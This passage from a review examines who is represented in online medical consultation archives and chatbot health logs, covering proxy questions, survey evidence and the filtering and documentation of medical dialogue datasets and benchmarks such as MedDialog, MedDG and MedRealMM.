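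These results depend on staff entering the right code. The share of patients with an online code was 8.9% in the South West and 0.4% in the North East. Differences in software and coding habits surely explain more of this gap than differences between patients. In December 2020, the median practice recorded 0.9 codes per 1,000 patients, while the top tenth recorded at least 36, so the national profile disproportionately reflects the patients of the few practices that record the most codes.

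A practice can change the profile of its users by choosing whom to invite. In *Email Consultations Between Patients and Doctors in Primary Care*, two English family doctors offered email to selected patients, and 56% of the 85 who used it were men, mostly over 40. *Electronic Consultation in Primary Care Between Providers and Patients*, a systematic review, found that most users were women in most studies, but the typical user's age ranged from the thirties to over 60.

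A service's purpose also affects the topics in its records. Farr, Banks and colleagues (2018), in *Implementing online consultations in primary care*, reviewed 485 online requests to eight English practices and found that 22.5% were administrative, such as requests for test results. *Patients' Use of e-Consultations as an Alternative to Other General Practitioner Services* reports a survey of 13,011 users, of whom 38% wanted a sick certificate and only 23% had a new health problem. Much of the training data built from such requests would concern paperwork.

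Online consultation in England has grown substantially since 2020. Every GP practice has had to keep its online form open during core hours since October 2025, according to Digital Health's *Online GP consultation submissions rise to 6.5m a month* (2025). NHS England's *Submissions via Online Consultation Systems in General Practice, May 2026* (2026) counted 8.0 million submissions that month, 5.5 million of them clinical, even though several suppliers sent incomplete data. With about 64 million registered patients, that is about 28 submissions per 1,000 patients each week, up from about 10 in early 2021. As the form becomes the normal way to reach a doctor, its users have probably become more like other patients. The monthly totals can't confirm this because they don't describe the people who send the submissions.

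### Why some groups ask more than others

Wang and colleagues suggest that women use Haodf more partly because of pregnancy and reproductive health. In their counts, women aged 20 to 39 had 5.8 million more consultations than men of the same age. Excluding gynaecology, prenatal check-ups, assisted reproduction and men's urological problems would reduce the gap to about 2.2 million. These topics account for roughly 60% of the gap, assuming that few consultations count under two topics. Women in this age group also had almost twice as many consultations about skin as men, which pregnancy is unlikely to explain. Some of the peak may also come from questions asked on someone else's behalf but recorded under the asker's details.

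Both Chinese teams think that embarrassment leads people with gynaecological, urological or sexual problems to consult online. The pattern among men is consistent with this, since urology makes up 13% of men's consultations at ages 20 to 39 but only 4% at 40 to 59, even though prostate trouble becomes more common with age. But young men may also consult online because their problems are mild and need no examination. The records can't distinguish between these explanations, and neither team asked patients why they consulted online.

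Jiang and colleagues say skin diseases are common in online consultations because a photograph shows the doctor much of what they would see in a clinic. *Using an Internet-Based Hospital to Address Maldistribution of Health Care Resources* (He, Zhou and colleagues, 2018) offers some support for this idea from a different kind of service. It covers 67,740 people who consulted a hospital in Guangzhou from about 300 rural health stations, where staff measured their vital signs and connected them to a doctor. Dermatologists took part, yet no skin disease was among the ten most common diagnoses. People with a rash may see little point in travelling to a health station when they could send a picture from home, though rural patients may also differ from app users in other ways.

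For older people, Wang and colleagues blame technology that is hard to use. Digital skill does matter for some services. In a Finnish study covered by the review *Digital Inequalities in the Use of eHealth Services*, people with good digital skills had about 11 times the odds of booking appointments online. In *Disparities in the use of remote general practice consultations*, Aminu, Sinclair and colleagues (2025) analysed the records of 19 million adults in England and counted telephone calls as remote consultations, along with video and written contacts. Before the pandemic, people aged 85 and over were the age group most likely to have their consultations remotely. During the pandemic they came second, after people aged 18 to 49.

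Very old patients do receive remote care when a telephone is enough, and a dataset of written exchanges will miss many of them. Screens may not be the reason, since practices often decide how to reply and may telephone patients who are too frail to travel. Staff at the rural stations in Guangdong helped patients who could not read, yet only 6.7% of users were over 60, which is evidence against a purely technical explanation. Only 3.9% were children under 10, so the peak among small children also depends on the service. Parents may prefer to ask from home at night, and older people may have illnesses for which they want a physical examination.

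Price seems to explain less about patients' ages than one might expect. Haodf's doctors gave 31% of their consultations free in 2020 and 9% the next year, but Wang and colleagues found that the age distribution stayed much the same from year to year. If fees were the main obstacle for older patients, their share should have risen noticeably in 2020, though the pandemic makes this comparison less reliable. Paediatrics was among the busiest departments even though it was one of the three most expensive, with a median fee of 60 yuan.

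Fees may keep poor patients away even if they do not change the age mix, but Haodf's records do not include income, so they cannot be used to check this. A gap can also exist without fees. Consulting a doctor is free in England, yet people in the most deprived areas were less likely to have an online code (4.0%) than people in the least deprived areas (5.8%). When Aminu and colleagues included telephone calls, the difference reversed, and patients in the least deprived areas had the lowest probability of a remote consultation. The online form, or the way practices introduced it, therefore seems a more likely obstacle than consulting remotely.

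### Hospital patients and English-language sites

Hospital outpatients would be the natural comparison for anyone who wants to use an online archive in a clinic, but good studies comparing them with online patients are scarce. Jiang and colleagues make the comparison mostly without figures. Online gynaecology consultations are largely about periods, vaginal infections and pregnancy, while cancers, ovarian cysts and complications of pregnancy are more common in hospitals. Urinary infections are common in both places, but kidney stones, cancers and injuries are uncommon online. In paediatrics, respiratory infections are the most common problem both online and among outpatients in Hangzhou. The next most common problems in the Hangzhou hospitals are mostly fever, stomach pain and vomiting, whereas parents online ask about growth and nutrition.

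This comparison does not show how large the differences are for patients of the same age. Wang and colleagues cite a study that compared more similar patients, all of them outpatients with pain. Those who chose the internet hospital tended to be younger, employed and farther from the hospital.

Developers have taken large numbers of English consultations from iCliniq and HealthCareMagic, another site where people put questions to doctors, but no comparable profile of either site's users seems to exist. Assuming that they resemble Haodf's users would be risky, because the Chinese platforms already differ sharply from each other and an English-language site may draw patients from many countries with different health systems. Developers can count the ages that people happen to mention in these consultations, but they have no user statistics to check them against.

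### What the records leave out

A platform's records are excellent evidence of demand for its services. They can show which topics rise during an epidemic, which departments need more doctors at 9 PM, and how people describe a rash before it is diagnosed. For these purposes the users are the target population, and a record of every consultation is better than a survey. Researchers need only take care not to count consultations as people. Ping An's 35.3 million consultations came from 12.4 million users, an average of nearly three each. Wang and colleagues could not tell whether two Haodf consultations came from the same patient, so Haodf's archive cannot show how many people ask about eczema, let alone how many have it.

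People who never consult a doctor online are harder to study, because even a survey run by the platform will miss them. In the Guangdong study, 22% of the 22,740 users who gave interviews mentioned poor computer skills and 16% mentioned a language barrier, but all of them had managed to consult a doctor. The obstacles that stopped other villagers could be quite different, and identifying them would require a sample drawn from the villages.

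The records also usually end before the illness does. Ping An asks users to rate their consultations, but only 6% of consultations have a rating, and 93% of those ratings are full marks. A rating given at the end of a chat also cannot show whether the advice worked. The Guangdong team telephoned patients two to four weeks later and got answers from 12,450 of the 35,021 who had received a prescription. About 79% said they had recovered or were recovering, 17% reported no effect, and 416 said they had got worse.

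## Who asks, and on whose behalf

The age in a consultation record may belong to the asker or to the patient, and the field's name doesn't always make clear which. Wang and colleagues list "patient age" among the details they collected from Haodf, and the peak in patients under 5 fits that description, since children that young can't write their own consultations. Jiang and colleagues describe the field on Ping An Good Doctor as "age of the user", even though paediatrics is one of its busiest departments. The mean age is 27.3 years, with a standard deviation of 17.2. Adults alone would rarely produce such a low mean with such a wide spread, so many of these "users" are probably children whose parents wrote for them. Other parents may have left their own age on the account, but we can't tell how many from the published figures.

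### Three questions and five age tables

Suppose that an archive holds three messages (all invented), and that the service knows the age and sex of each account holder:

| Message | Asker | Patient | Relationship |
|---|---|---|---|
| "My son is three weeks old and feels hot. Do we need to go in tonight?" | Woman, 31 | Boy, 3 weeks | Mother asking for her son |
| "Dad has been coughing up blood since Sunday and won't see anyone." | Man, 45 | Man, age not stated | Son asking for his father |
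| "I've had an itchy rash on both arms for a week." | Woman, 29 | The same woman, 29 | Asking for herself |

A researcher who wants a table of ages has to choose a rule, and each of these five gives a different table:

| Rule | Under 20 | 20–39 | 40–59 | 60 and over | Unknown |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Account holder's age | 0 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Age written in the message | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
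| Age in the message, otherwise the account holder's | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Age in the message, otherwise the account holder's if they ask for themselves | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| The same, plus an age band inferred from the relationship | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

Under the first rule, the archive seems to contain no children or old people, although two of the three questions are about them. The third rule leaves no missing values, but it records the son's age as the father's. The last rule classifies all three correctly, because the father of a 45-year-old is almost certainly over 60.

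In a large archive, the weights can differ greatly depending on whether the researcher uses the account holders' ages or the patients'. Suppose 5% of questions come from account holders aged 60 or over asking about themselves, and another 5% come from younger people asking about parents over 60. To match the 18.7% of China's population aged 60 or over, the researcher would give that age group a weight of 3.7 using the account holders' ages, or 1.9 using the patients'.

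The safest approach is to record the asker's age, the patient's age and their relationship in separate fields, and to note whether each value came from the account, was stated in the message or was inferred. Each field should allow "unknown". A message may also involve more than one patient, as when a breastfeeding mother asks whether she can take a painkiller, or none, as when a student wants help with an essay on diabetes.

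### What the chatbot logs show

Chatbot companies hold many such questions, and two studies from 2026 looked at whose health they concern. *How people use Copilot for Health* (Costa-Gomes, Tolmachev and colleagues, 2026) analysed more than 500,000 health conversations with Microsoft's chatbot from January 2026. The researchers, who work at Microsoft, randomly sampled conversations from personal accounts worldwide, excluding business and school accounts. About 22% of the conversations came from the United States.

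Software first removed names, addresses and similar details, and a language model wrote a short English summary of each conversation. A classifier then assigned each conversation one of 12 purposes and recorded whether it concerned the user, a dependent, someone else or an unknown person. Clinical scientists labelled a sample by hand to check the purposes. The paper reports that they agreed with the classifier but gives no figure, and it mentions no check of the labels for whom the conversation concerned.

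Users were asking on behalf of a dependent in 14.5% of the conversations about symptoms and 14.9% of those about a particular condition, or about one in seven. These two purposes make up only 19% of the health conversations, so the proxy questions identified this way number roughly 14,000, or 2.8% of the whole sample. The full number is probably higher. Another 41% of the conversations asked for general information, and someone who asks about the side effects of metformin, a diabetes drug, may take it, have a mother who takes it, or just be curious.

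The share of Haodf consultations that are for children under 5 is almost as large as the share of Copilot symptom questions that are about dependents of any age. Parents may prefer a doctor when a small child is ill, or Copilot's users may have fewer small children. Costa-Gomes and colleagues don't report users' age or sex, so we can't tell from their figures which explanation is right. Their "dependent" label also covers patients who belong at opposite ends of an age table, such as a newborn and an 85-year-old father.

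Roy Chowdhury and Garimella (2026), in *How Safe Is ChatGPT Health Advice?*, had the users' details, but for far fewer people. They paid 1,252 ChatGPT users in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan to donate their complete chat histories and state their age and gender. The histories contained 202,590 conversations, and 15,555 of these, from 754 users, were about health. Depending on the country, between 46% and 64% of the health conversations concerned the user's own health. In three of the four countries, women asked for dependents much more often than men did:

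| Country | Women's health conversations about a dependent | Men's health conversations about a dependent | Women with any health conversation | Men with any health conversation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nigeria | 11% | 1% | 83 | 76 |
| Pakistan | 9% | 4% | 32 | 75 |
| Brazil | 6% | 1% | 92 | 72 |
| India | 3% | 3% | 77 | 247 |

The last two columns, calculated from the paper's percentages, show how few people these comparisons rest on. The typical user had 5 health conversations but the average was about 21, so a few heavy users supplied much of the data. One Pakistani mother with a chronically ill baby could noticeably raise the 9%. The researchers therefore treat their significance tests as only indicative. However, the gap appears in three countries, and in Nigeria and Brazil it is wide enough that chance seems unlikely to explain it.

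Users aged 18 to 25 asked almost no questions about dependents. Such questions were most common among users aged 26 to 35, at 11% in Nigeria and 12% in Pakistan. Many of these dependents are presumably small children, and a dataset that kept only the user's age would record them as patients aged about 30.

All the donors came from Clickworker, a website where people do small online jobs for pay, and all were willing to sell their chat history. In India, 76% of those with health conversations were men and 57% were 25 or younger. This convenience sample can't show how often Indians or Nigerians in general ask ChatGPT about their children, but it is better evidence that askers' sex and age are related to whose health they ask about.

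### How safe the answers were

Roy Chowdhury and Garimella also had a Google model, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, rate the safety of ChatGPT's replies. It rated each reply for the likelihood of harm, the severity of that harm and the safeguards in the reply, then gave an overall score from 1 to 7. They called a conversation high-risk if any reply scored 3 or less. By this measure, 21% of health conversations in Nigeria were high-risk, 22% in both India and Brazil, and 26% in Pakistan. The rate was between 33% and 48% for questions about symptoms and conditions.

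One of the researchers read 128 high-risk conversations and found a concrete fault in every one. In 15, the advice was unsafe because the patient was an infant, an older child or someone else at special risk. ChatGPT advised against tuberculosis screening for one infant exposed to the disease, so the person in danger had never used the chatbot. This reading suggests the judge seldom raised false alarms, but it can't show how many unsafe replies the judge missed. Nobody followed up with the patients, so the scores measure apparent risk, not actual harm. The share of high-risk conversations rose from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5.1 in all four countries, but results were mixed for GPT-5.2, the newest model in the data.

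For 5,657 conversations, the judge also received a profile of the user, compiled from health details in earlier conversations. With the profile, it rated 45% of these conversations high-risk, up from 29% without it. Its reason for the higher rating is often plausible, as when ChatGPT recommended heavy lifting to someone who had had surgery on the small intestine.

Proxy questions make this result harder to interpret, because the model that compiled the profiles was instructed to treat everything in a conversation as describing one user. If a man asks about his father's heart failure in March, heart failure may enter his own profile and make ordinary fitness advice look dangerous in June. Fitness conversations showed the largest increase in every country, at 26 to 30 percentage points. Questions about dependents are probably too rare to explain most of that increase, but an illness wrongly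 attributed to the user would stay in the profile for every later conversation. Reporting the scores separately for people who asked only about themselves would show how much these errors affect the result.

### Surveys of people who may never have asked

Surveys can reach people who never asked anything and so don't appear in logs. Survey researchers have for years studied searches about other people's health, which they call "surrogate seeking" or "proxy seeking". *Contexts and Outcomes of Proxy Online Health Information Seeking*, a review, cites a telephone survey of 18,750 Europeans in which 61% of those who looked for health information online had done so for someone else. About a quarter of this group, or 16% of all online health seekers, searched only for others. *Refined Analysis of Older eHealth Users From an Agency Perspective* cites two American surveys from 2011 and 2012 that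 put the share of surrogate seekers at 67% and 54%.

These figures can be consistent with Copilot's one in seven because the surveys counted people and the Copilot study counted conversations. Suppose every user had six conversations about their own health and one about their child's. A survey would count all of them as surrogate seekers, but only 14% of the conversations in the logs would be on someone else's behalf.

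*Online Health Information Seeking by Parents for Their Children*, a review, cites large studies suggesting that about half of online health searches are for someone else. That figure is harder to reconcile with the logs. People may search for their relatives more often than they ask a chatbot about them. The classifier may also miss proxy questions that the askers would have reported in a survey, since people can ask about a drug without mentioning who takes it.

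For chatbots, three American surveys from 2026 give similar overall figures:

- Kikuchi, Pasquini and Yam (2026), in *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health*, report that 34% of adults use chatbots for at least one of eight health reasons. The Pew Research Center surveyed 3,488 people in June.
- KFF (2026), a health policy organisation, found that 32% of adults had used AI for health information or advice in the past year. It polled 1,343 people in February and March.
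- In a separate poll of 2,480 people in May, KFF (2026) found that 29% did so at least once a month, up from 17% in June 2024.

Use of chatbots for health falls with age, most steeply after 65. A Pew Research Center chart from the June survey shows that 44% of adults aged 18 to 29 use them this way, compared with 40% of those aged 30 to 49, 32% of those aged 50 to 64, and 17% of those 65 and over. People 65 and over are about 23% of American adults, so they would make up about 12% of the adults who use chatbots for health. The age gap varies by subject. In KFF's poll in February and March, 28% of adults under 30 had asked AI about their mental health, compared with 8% of those aged 50 and over.

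All three surveys relied mainly on random selection. Pew now recruits its panel from a random sample of postal addresses, interviews some members by telephone and weights the answers to match the population. People can still decline to join the panel or leave it later, and the cumulative response rate, which accounts for both, was 3%. If interest in technology makes people more likely to stay, and the weights don't correct for this, the 34% is too high.

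Yun and Bickmore (2025) instead used a convenience sample of 297 people who take paid surveys on the website Prolific. Of these, 21% used chatbots for health information, well below the 2026 figures, even though such people spend a lot of time online. Timing probably explains more of the difference than sampling does, since the paper appeared in March 2025 and use was growing fast. Use was also weakly correlated with age (−0.16), with older people using chatbots less. The probability surveys also found a decline with age, but a convenience sample could not have shown that 17% of Americans over 65 use chatbots for health.

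Even a random sample can't show how often people ask about someone else's health if the questionnaire doesn't cover it. None of the eight reasons listed in Pew Research Center's *American Trends Panel Wave 195* (2026) concerns whose health the user had in mind. KFF reports on people who wanted advice about their own physical or mental health, so a father who used a chatbot only for his daughter may have answered no. In *LLMs for health*, Beets, Jansen and colleagues (2026) recruited 1,388 adults from a Dutch panel based on the population register and asked them to imagine using a chatbot for an illness. In their example scenarios, the respondent is the one who is ill, as in "Imagine you have anemia".

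The 17% therefore measures how many older Americans ask chatbots about health, but not how many are asked about. Pew's target population also excludes people in institutions such as nursing homes, whose sons and daughters may often ask on their behalf. A survey could fill much of this gap by asking whose health the respondent last asked about and how old that person was.

### What changes when someone else asks

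In a proxy question, someone other than the patient describes the symptoms. The mother can see that her baby is feeding badly, but she can't tell whether his ear hurts. The son may know about the blood but not about the weight his father has lost. Costa-Gomes and colleagues think that questions about dependents may be less accurate or complete, although they did not measure this. A patient who doesn't mention chest pain probably has none, or at least none that worries them, but a relative who doesn't mention it may not know whether the patient has it. A model trained on both kinds of message, without a label for who wrote them, will treat an unmentioned symptom the same way in both.

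Relatives also notice things that patients can't report, such as a seizure, pauses in breathing during sleep or growing confusion. They bring in patients the data would otherwise lack. *Self- and surrogate-seeking of information about mental health and illness in Germany* points out that some people are too ill to look for information, or lack the skill or motivation, and that family and friends then find and filter it for them. *Contexts and Outcomes of Proxy Online Health Information Seeking* describes three-generation Singaporean households in which children and grandchildren are vital sources of health information for the grandparents. Dropping all proxy questions to get a cleaner dataset would remove the babies and many of the frailest old people.

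The carer's worry also affects which cases enter the data. If anxious parents ask about mild coughs that calmer parents ignore, the archive will contain many mild coughs, and a model trained on it will underestimate the risk for babies whose parents rarely ask. Worry may also affect how often people ask. Studies in the same review found that unpaid carers searched on behalf of others more, and more constantly, than people who weren't carers. One worried parent may therefore supply many questions about the same cough.

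The doctor's or chatbot's answer goes to the asker, who decides what to do with it. *How People Use Web-Based Parenting Information to Support Others* describes how proxy seekers can hold information back to avoid overloading the patient or to prevent conflict. A record may therefore contain good advice that the patient never heard, which matters when linking the advice to what happened next.

Consent is also harder when the patient is another adult. A parent can normally make decisions for a baby, but a 45-year-old cannot make them for a father who is able to decide for himself. The father who won't see a doctor has not agreed to his son describing his symptoms to a website, let alone to a company training a model on them. The donors in Roy Chowdhury and Garimella's study consented to share their histories, but the paper does not discuss the relatives whose illnesses appear in them. A program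 on each donor's computer removed names and email addresses before the upload, but anyone who recognises the donor can still identify the patient from the words "my father".

### Many questions do not guarantee good coverage

An archive can include many children without representing children well. *The practice of internet hospital for pediatric patients* compares children seen online with children seen in person. Those under 6 made up 77% of the 266,321 patients in online consultations but only 50% of the 14.5 million patients seen in person over the same period. A dataset built from these online consultations would consist entirely of children, but it would overrepresent those under 6 relative to in-person care.

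It would still include about 62,000 patients aged 6 or over, which may be plenty for training a model if the records give their ages. But collecting more questions can't by itself fill the gaps that arise when parents ask for their children. On HealthTap, a parent or guardian is supposed to ask for anyone under 16. A 15-year-old who is worried about pregnancy or self-harm may prefer not to ask at all, so the questions that teenagers most want to keep private are likely to be missing.

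For old people, coverage depends on having someone to ask on their behalf. In an invented group of 1,000 people over 80, 600 have a relative who would go online for them. Over a year, relatives ask on behalf of 180 of these 600 (30%), and 20 of the other 400 (5%) ask for themselves. The archive then covers 200 of the 1,000, but 90% of those 200 have such a relative, compared with 60% of the whole group.

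The European survey suggests that real archives are skewed the same way, since people who searched on behalf of others were more likely to live with someone and mostly did so for partners, children and other family. Such an archive probably lacks old people who live alone, who may lie on the floor for hours after a fall. Giving more weight to every patient over 80 would mostly add weight to those with attentive families. To correct the imbalance, a developer would need to know which patients have someone to ask for them, but Haodf's consultation form has no field for that.

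## What published datasets keep, remove and disclose

Published datasets often lack patient details that the consultation platforms hold. A developer who wants to compare a dataset's patients with a target population usually has only the records, a paper and perhaps a download page to work from.

Four datasets for training medical chatbots come wholly or partly from Chinese sites. MedDialog, by He and colleagues, combines conversations from Haodf with English ones from iCliniq and HealthCareMagic. *MedDG* (Liu, Tang and colleagues, 2020) contains stomach and bowel consultations from Doctor Chunyu, with symptoms, diseases and medicines labelled. For *MidMed*, Shi, Liu and colleagues (2023) hired crowdworkers to rewrite conversations from MedDialog. The Large-scale Chinese Medical Dialogue Corpora (LCMDC), described in *Building a Chinese Medical Dialogue System* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2024),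 come from Quick Doctor. Wang, Li and colleagues are a different team from the one that studied Haodf's users.

Three other datasets serve mainly to test models. *MedRealMM* (Zhou, Shi and colleagues, 2026) uses private consultations from JD Health, whose internet hospital handled more than 180 million consultations in 2024. *LiveMedBench* (Yan, Ji and colleagues, 2026) uses cases from four medical websites. HealthBench, which OpenAI released in 2025, contains 5,000 conversations between simulated users and an AI system. Rajkomar, Sudarshan and colleagues at Apple later counted HealthBench's questions by whose health they concern (*The Validity Gap in Health AI Evaluation*, 2026).

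| Dataset and source | Size | Main filters | Age and sex | Region | Proxy questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedDialog: Haodf, iCliniq, HealthCareMagic | 3.4 million Chinese and 0.26 million English conversations | Only what the sites display | No field | 31 Chinese regions, no shares | No label |
| MedDG: Doctor Chunyu | 17,864 conversations | Gastroenterology; 10–50 messages; no images or sound | None; ages treated as private | None; addresses treated as private | No label |
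| MidMed: MedDialog's Haodf part | 8,175 rewritten conversations | Four departments; more than four messages | Deleted | Deleted | No label |
| LCMDC: Quick Doctor | 472,418 question-and-answer pairs, plus two sets for triage | Very short entries dropped | Mostly female, mostly aged 10–30 | No figures | No label |
| MedRealMM: JD Health | 5,620 cases | An image from the patient; 5–30 turns; common departments capped | In the records, but no totals | No figures | No label |
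| LiveMedBench: iCliniq, Student Doctor Network, DXY, Medlive | 2,756 cases | No images; enough detail; advice that agrees with medical evidence | No figures | Language only | No label |
| HealthBench: simulated users | 5,000 conversations, 3,692 of them from consumers | Not comparable | Outside count: 1.9% aged 65 or over, 10.1% children | No figures | Outside count: 15.6% |

Apart from HealthBench, only LCMDC comes with a breakdown by age and sex. Its chart describes the millions of entries that Wang, Li and colleagues first collected, so the released questions could have a different mix of ages and sexes. They also call the people in the chart "users", so a reader can't tell whether a 25-year-old is ill or is asking about a baby.

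### One dataset, several sizes

Even MedDialog's reported size varies by source. He and colleagues report 1.1 million Chinese conversations in the abstract of their preprint, while Zeng, Yang and colleagues (2020) report 3.4 million in the later conference paper. *Dataset Card for MedDialog*, the description that accompanies the data on the popular download site Hugging Face, lists 1.1 million in its summary, 1.9 million for the raw Chinese file and 3.4 million for the processed one.

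The size of the English part varies even more. The summary on the card gives 0.26 million conversations, but the processed English version has only 603. The sample shown from it is about a sore throat in March 2020, at the start of the pandemic. If the other 602 are similar, a developer who loads this version gets only conversations about patients' concerns during a few unusual weeks. The card also lists HealthTap as a source in one place and omits it in two others.

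A patient profile calculated from one version of a dataset may not hold for another. If the Chinese part tripled between the preprint and the conference paper, the added conversations could come from other years or departments, and readers can't check this from the totals.

Nine headings on the card are followed only by the placeholder "[More Information Needed]", including those for who wrote the messages, what personal information the data contain, their biases and other known limitations. In the card's Chinese example, a parent asks about a 22-month-old boy, and the question is again labelled "Patient".

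MedDialog's age mix is undocumented but perhaps recoverable. Each raw record includes the web address of the original consultation on Haodf, which displays the patient's age, so a researcher could in principle look up a random sample of pages. Four hundred ages would be enough to estimate any age band's share to within about 5 percentage points, provided that the missing pages don't differ much from the surviving ones. Some datasets with stricter privacy rules don't allow the age mix to be recovered.

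### What the filters remove

Liu and colleagues chose gastroenterology for MedDG because its questions are common and varied, and because doctors can often give initial advice on stomach problems without an examination. These are good reasons for building a chatbot for stomach problems, but a gastroenterology archive probably has few babies. Babies often have diarrhoea, but their parents may take them to a paediatrician instead.

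MidMed covers four departments: eyes, skin, digestion, and ear, nose and throat. Shi and colleagues kept these because their recruited medical students were experts in them. This leaves out gynaecology, obstetrics and paediatrics, which made up about a third of consultations on Ping An Good Doctor. The filter may have brought MidMed's age mix closer to the census by removing groups that online platforms over-represent, but readers can't check this because Shi and colleagues also removed the patients' ages.

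Minimum lengths probably do more harm than they appear to, because they can exclude correct urgent advice. Suppose a mother writes that her three-week-old baby has a fever, and the doctor correctly replies that she must go to the hospital at once. The exchange ends after two messages, so it would be excluded by MedDG's minimum of ten messages, MidMed's minimum of five and MedRealMM's minimum of five turns. LCMDC has no minimum number of messages, but it excludes entries in which the question and reply were shorter than ten characters. This rule could also remove terse emergency advice, since "Go to the hospital immediately" takes about five characters in Chinese.

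Dataset builders set these minimums because short conversations are often poor data. Shi and colleagues observed this in MedDialog, where Chinese conversations average 3.3 messages, so a minimum of five would probably remove most of them. The English conversations have about two messages each, typically a question and an answer, so MedDG's rule would remove nearly all of them. Training a model only on the longer conversations will give it many examples of doctors asking follow-up questions but few of doctors ending a chat because the patient needs urgent care.

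Liu and colleagues discarded every conversation with an image or a sound recording, while for MedRealMM, Zhou and colleagues kept only those in which the patient had uploaded a medical image. MedRealMM therefore excludes a father who describes his daughter's stomach ache only in words. Many of its images are laboratory reports, prescriptions or scans, so it probably has an unusually large share of patients who have already seen a doctor in person. Liu and colleagues' exclusion of sound recordings may remove people who find typing hard, including some older people.

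MedDG's rules on length and media together cut more than 100,000 conversations to 17,864, a reduction of over 80%. Liu and colleagues don't report how many conversations each rule removed or whether the patients in them differed from those who remained. They could have compared the most common symptoms before and after filtering, even without knowing anyone's age.

LiveMedBench filters out questions that lack detail. For each question, a language model lists the facts a doctor would need to answer it safely, such as when a headache began and how bad it is. Yan and colleagues keep the case only if the patient's account supplies more than half of them. This makes grading fairer, because a model can't give good advice without the facts, but it also favours people who know which details a doctor needs. A son may know that his father is coughing up blood, but not for how long or whether he has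 lost weight, so his question is less likely to pass. The filter may therefore remove proxy questions more often than questions people ask about themselves.

### When privacy rules delete the patient's age

Liu and colleagues treated ages as private information, like telephone numbers and addresses. They wrote rules to find all three in MedDG, checked the results by hand and asked the people labelling the data to report anything private. They found no sensitive information and noted that Doctor Chunyu had filtered the conversations before displaying them. This is reassuring for the patients, but it also suggests that researchers will find few ages in the text from which to work out the patients' age mix.

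Shi and colleagues went further with MidMed, using a program to delete sentences that gave a patient's name, sex or region. Crowdworkers then removed any remaining details of this kind, including ages. They also took turns playing doctor and patient, starting from the original conversation, so the words in MidMed are theirs, whatever the age of the patients on Haodf. Deleting "my daughter" because it reveals the patient's sex could also make a parent's question seem to come from the patient.

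The loss also affects training, since deleting "three weeks old" from a message about a fever removes the fact that makes the fever urgent.

In MedRealMM, Zhou and colleagues masked names, identity numbers, hospitals, full dates and any place smaller than a city, but kept age and sex as clinical information. The model that grades the answers receives both. Zhou and colleagues didn't publish totals by age and sex, but anyone with access to the records should be able to count them.

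Keeping ages in individual records carries some risk, since an exact age combined with a rare disease and a city may identify someone. A table of totals carries far less risk. *Accounting for Irregular State Transitions through Belief Estimation in Online Medical Consultation* (2026) includes one for a test set of 450 online consultations, in which 56% of the cases concern women or girls, 12% patients under 18 and 2% patients aged 75 or over. The table also gives the number of cases for each month.

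A dataset builder can publish a table counting patients by age and still delete every age from the records. MidMed's crowdworkers had to find the ages to remove them, so they could have counted them at the same time. MedDG's builders would have had to ask the website, Doctor Chunyu, for totals, because it had removed private details before they received the data.

### Rebalancing the departments in MedRealMM

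JD Health's raw consultations are mostly about skin, internal medicine and children's health. To stop these from dominating MedRealMM, Zhou and colleagues capped the number of cases from the busiest departments and oversampled the rare ones. The finished test set covers 64 departments.

Sampling extra cases from small departments gives much better estimates of a model's performance in them. Suppose that 40% of a platform's consultations concern skin problems and 0.4% concern rheumatology. A random sample of 1,000 would contain about 400 skin cases and four rheumatology cases. If a model's scores have a standard deviation of 25 points from case to case, its average on four cases has a margin of error of about 25 points, which is too wide to be useful. With 100 rheumatology cases, the margin falls to about 5 points.

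With the cap, however, the overall average no longer describes the platform. Suppose a model scores 55 on skin problems and 35 on everything else. If skin problems make up 40% of the platform's cases, the model would average 43 on the platform's own mix. If the cap reduces them to 10% of the test set, the average falls to 37, although the model answers every question just as well as before. A developer can recover the 43 by giving each skin case a weight of 4 and each other case a weight of two-thirds. Calculating these weights requires the platform's original shares, but Zhou and colleagues describe the original imbalance only in words.

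The cap on departments probably also lowered the share of children, because paediatrics was one of the busiest. The privacy rules may have changed the age mix again, because Zhou and colleagues removed cases in which the diagnosis depended on a photograph of the patient's whole face. This probably excluded some teenagers with acne. They then used language models to find points in the remaining conversations where the doctor had to make a substantial medical judgement and the image mattered to it. They removed conversations without such a point, which makes the test harder and less representative of ordinary consultations on the platform.

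Each test case stops at the chosen moment, and the model writes the doctor's next reply. Another model grades this reply against criteria reviewed by doctors, adding points for good advice and subtracting them for mistakes. Zhou and colleagues tested 19 models. None scored as high as the platform doctors' original replies, and the best model scored around 50 out of 100. Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 met more of the positive criteria than the doctors did, but also made more of the listed mistakes.

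The doctors' lead over the best model was small. On a sample of 200 cases, Claude Opus 4.7 scored 50.7 and the original replies 50.3, while doctors who had plenty of time and could consult reference works scored 60.1. The first draft of each list of criteria also came from the original doctor's reply, which gave the original replies an advantage that later revisions by doctors should have reduced but may not have eliminated. Newer models have appeared since, so the ranking is best treated as a mid-2026 result.

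The gap is so small that the choice of departments could matter. Claude Opus 4.7 scored between 51 and 58 in nearly all the main specialty groups, so its average depends little on the mix. But in traditional Chinese medicine the doctors beat the best model by 14 points. If the gap elsewhere were close to zero, raising that specialty's share of the test by 10 percentage points would add about 1.4 points to the doctors' overall lead. A hospital that knows its own mix of departments would therefore find the results for each department more useful than the overall ranking.

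### Test sets from other sources

Some of LiveMedBench's cases come from doctors and medical students rather than patients. They were posted on the Student Doctor Network, where medical students and doctors talk to each other, or on Medlive, a site mainly for doctors. A doctor describing a patient to colleagues chooses the relevant facts and uses the right terms, which a frightened relative can't be expected to do. A high score on these cases would therefore be weak evidence that a model understands what such a relative writes.

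Yan and colleagues add new cases every week so that they can test models on questions posted after the models' training data ends. This avoids a problem with MedDialog and other old public archives, where a model may have been trained on both the question and the doctor's answer. In February 2026, the best of 38 models, GPT-5.2, scored 39.2%, and 32 models did worse on cases posted after their training data ended.

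LiveMedBench's mix of specialties depends on which questions people post on four sites and which of these pass the filters, rather than on how common the diseases are, although Yan and colleagues describe it as "reflecting real-world prevalence". The three largest specialties are digestive and liver diseases, with 375 cases, urology, with 210, and psychiatry, with 205. On Ping An Good Doctor, the three largest were gynaecology and obstetrics, dermatology, and paediatrics.

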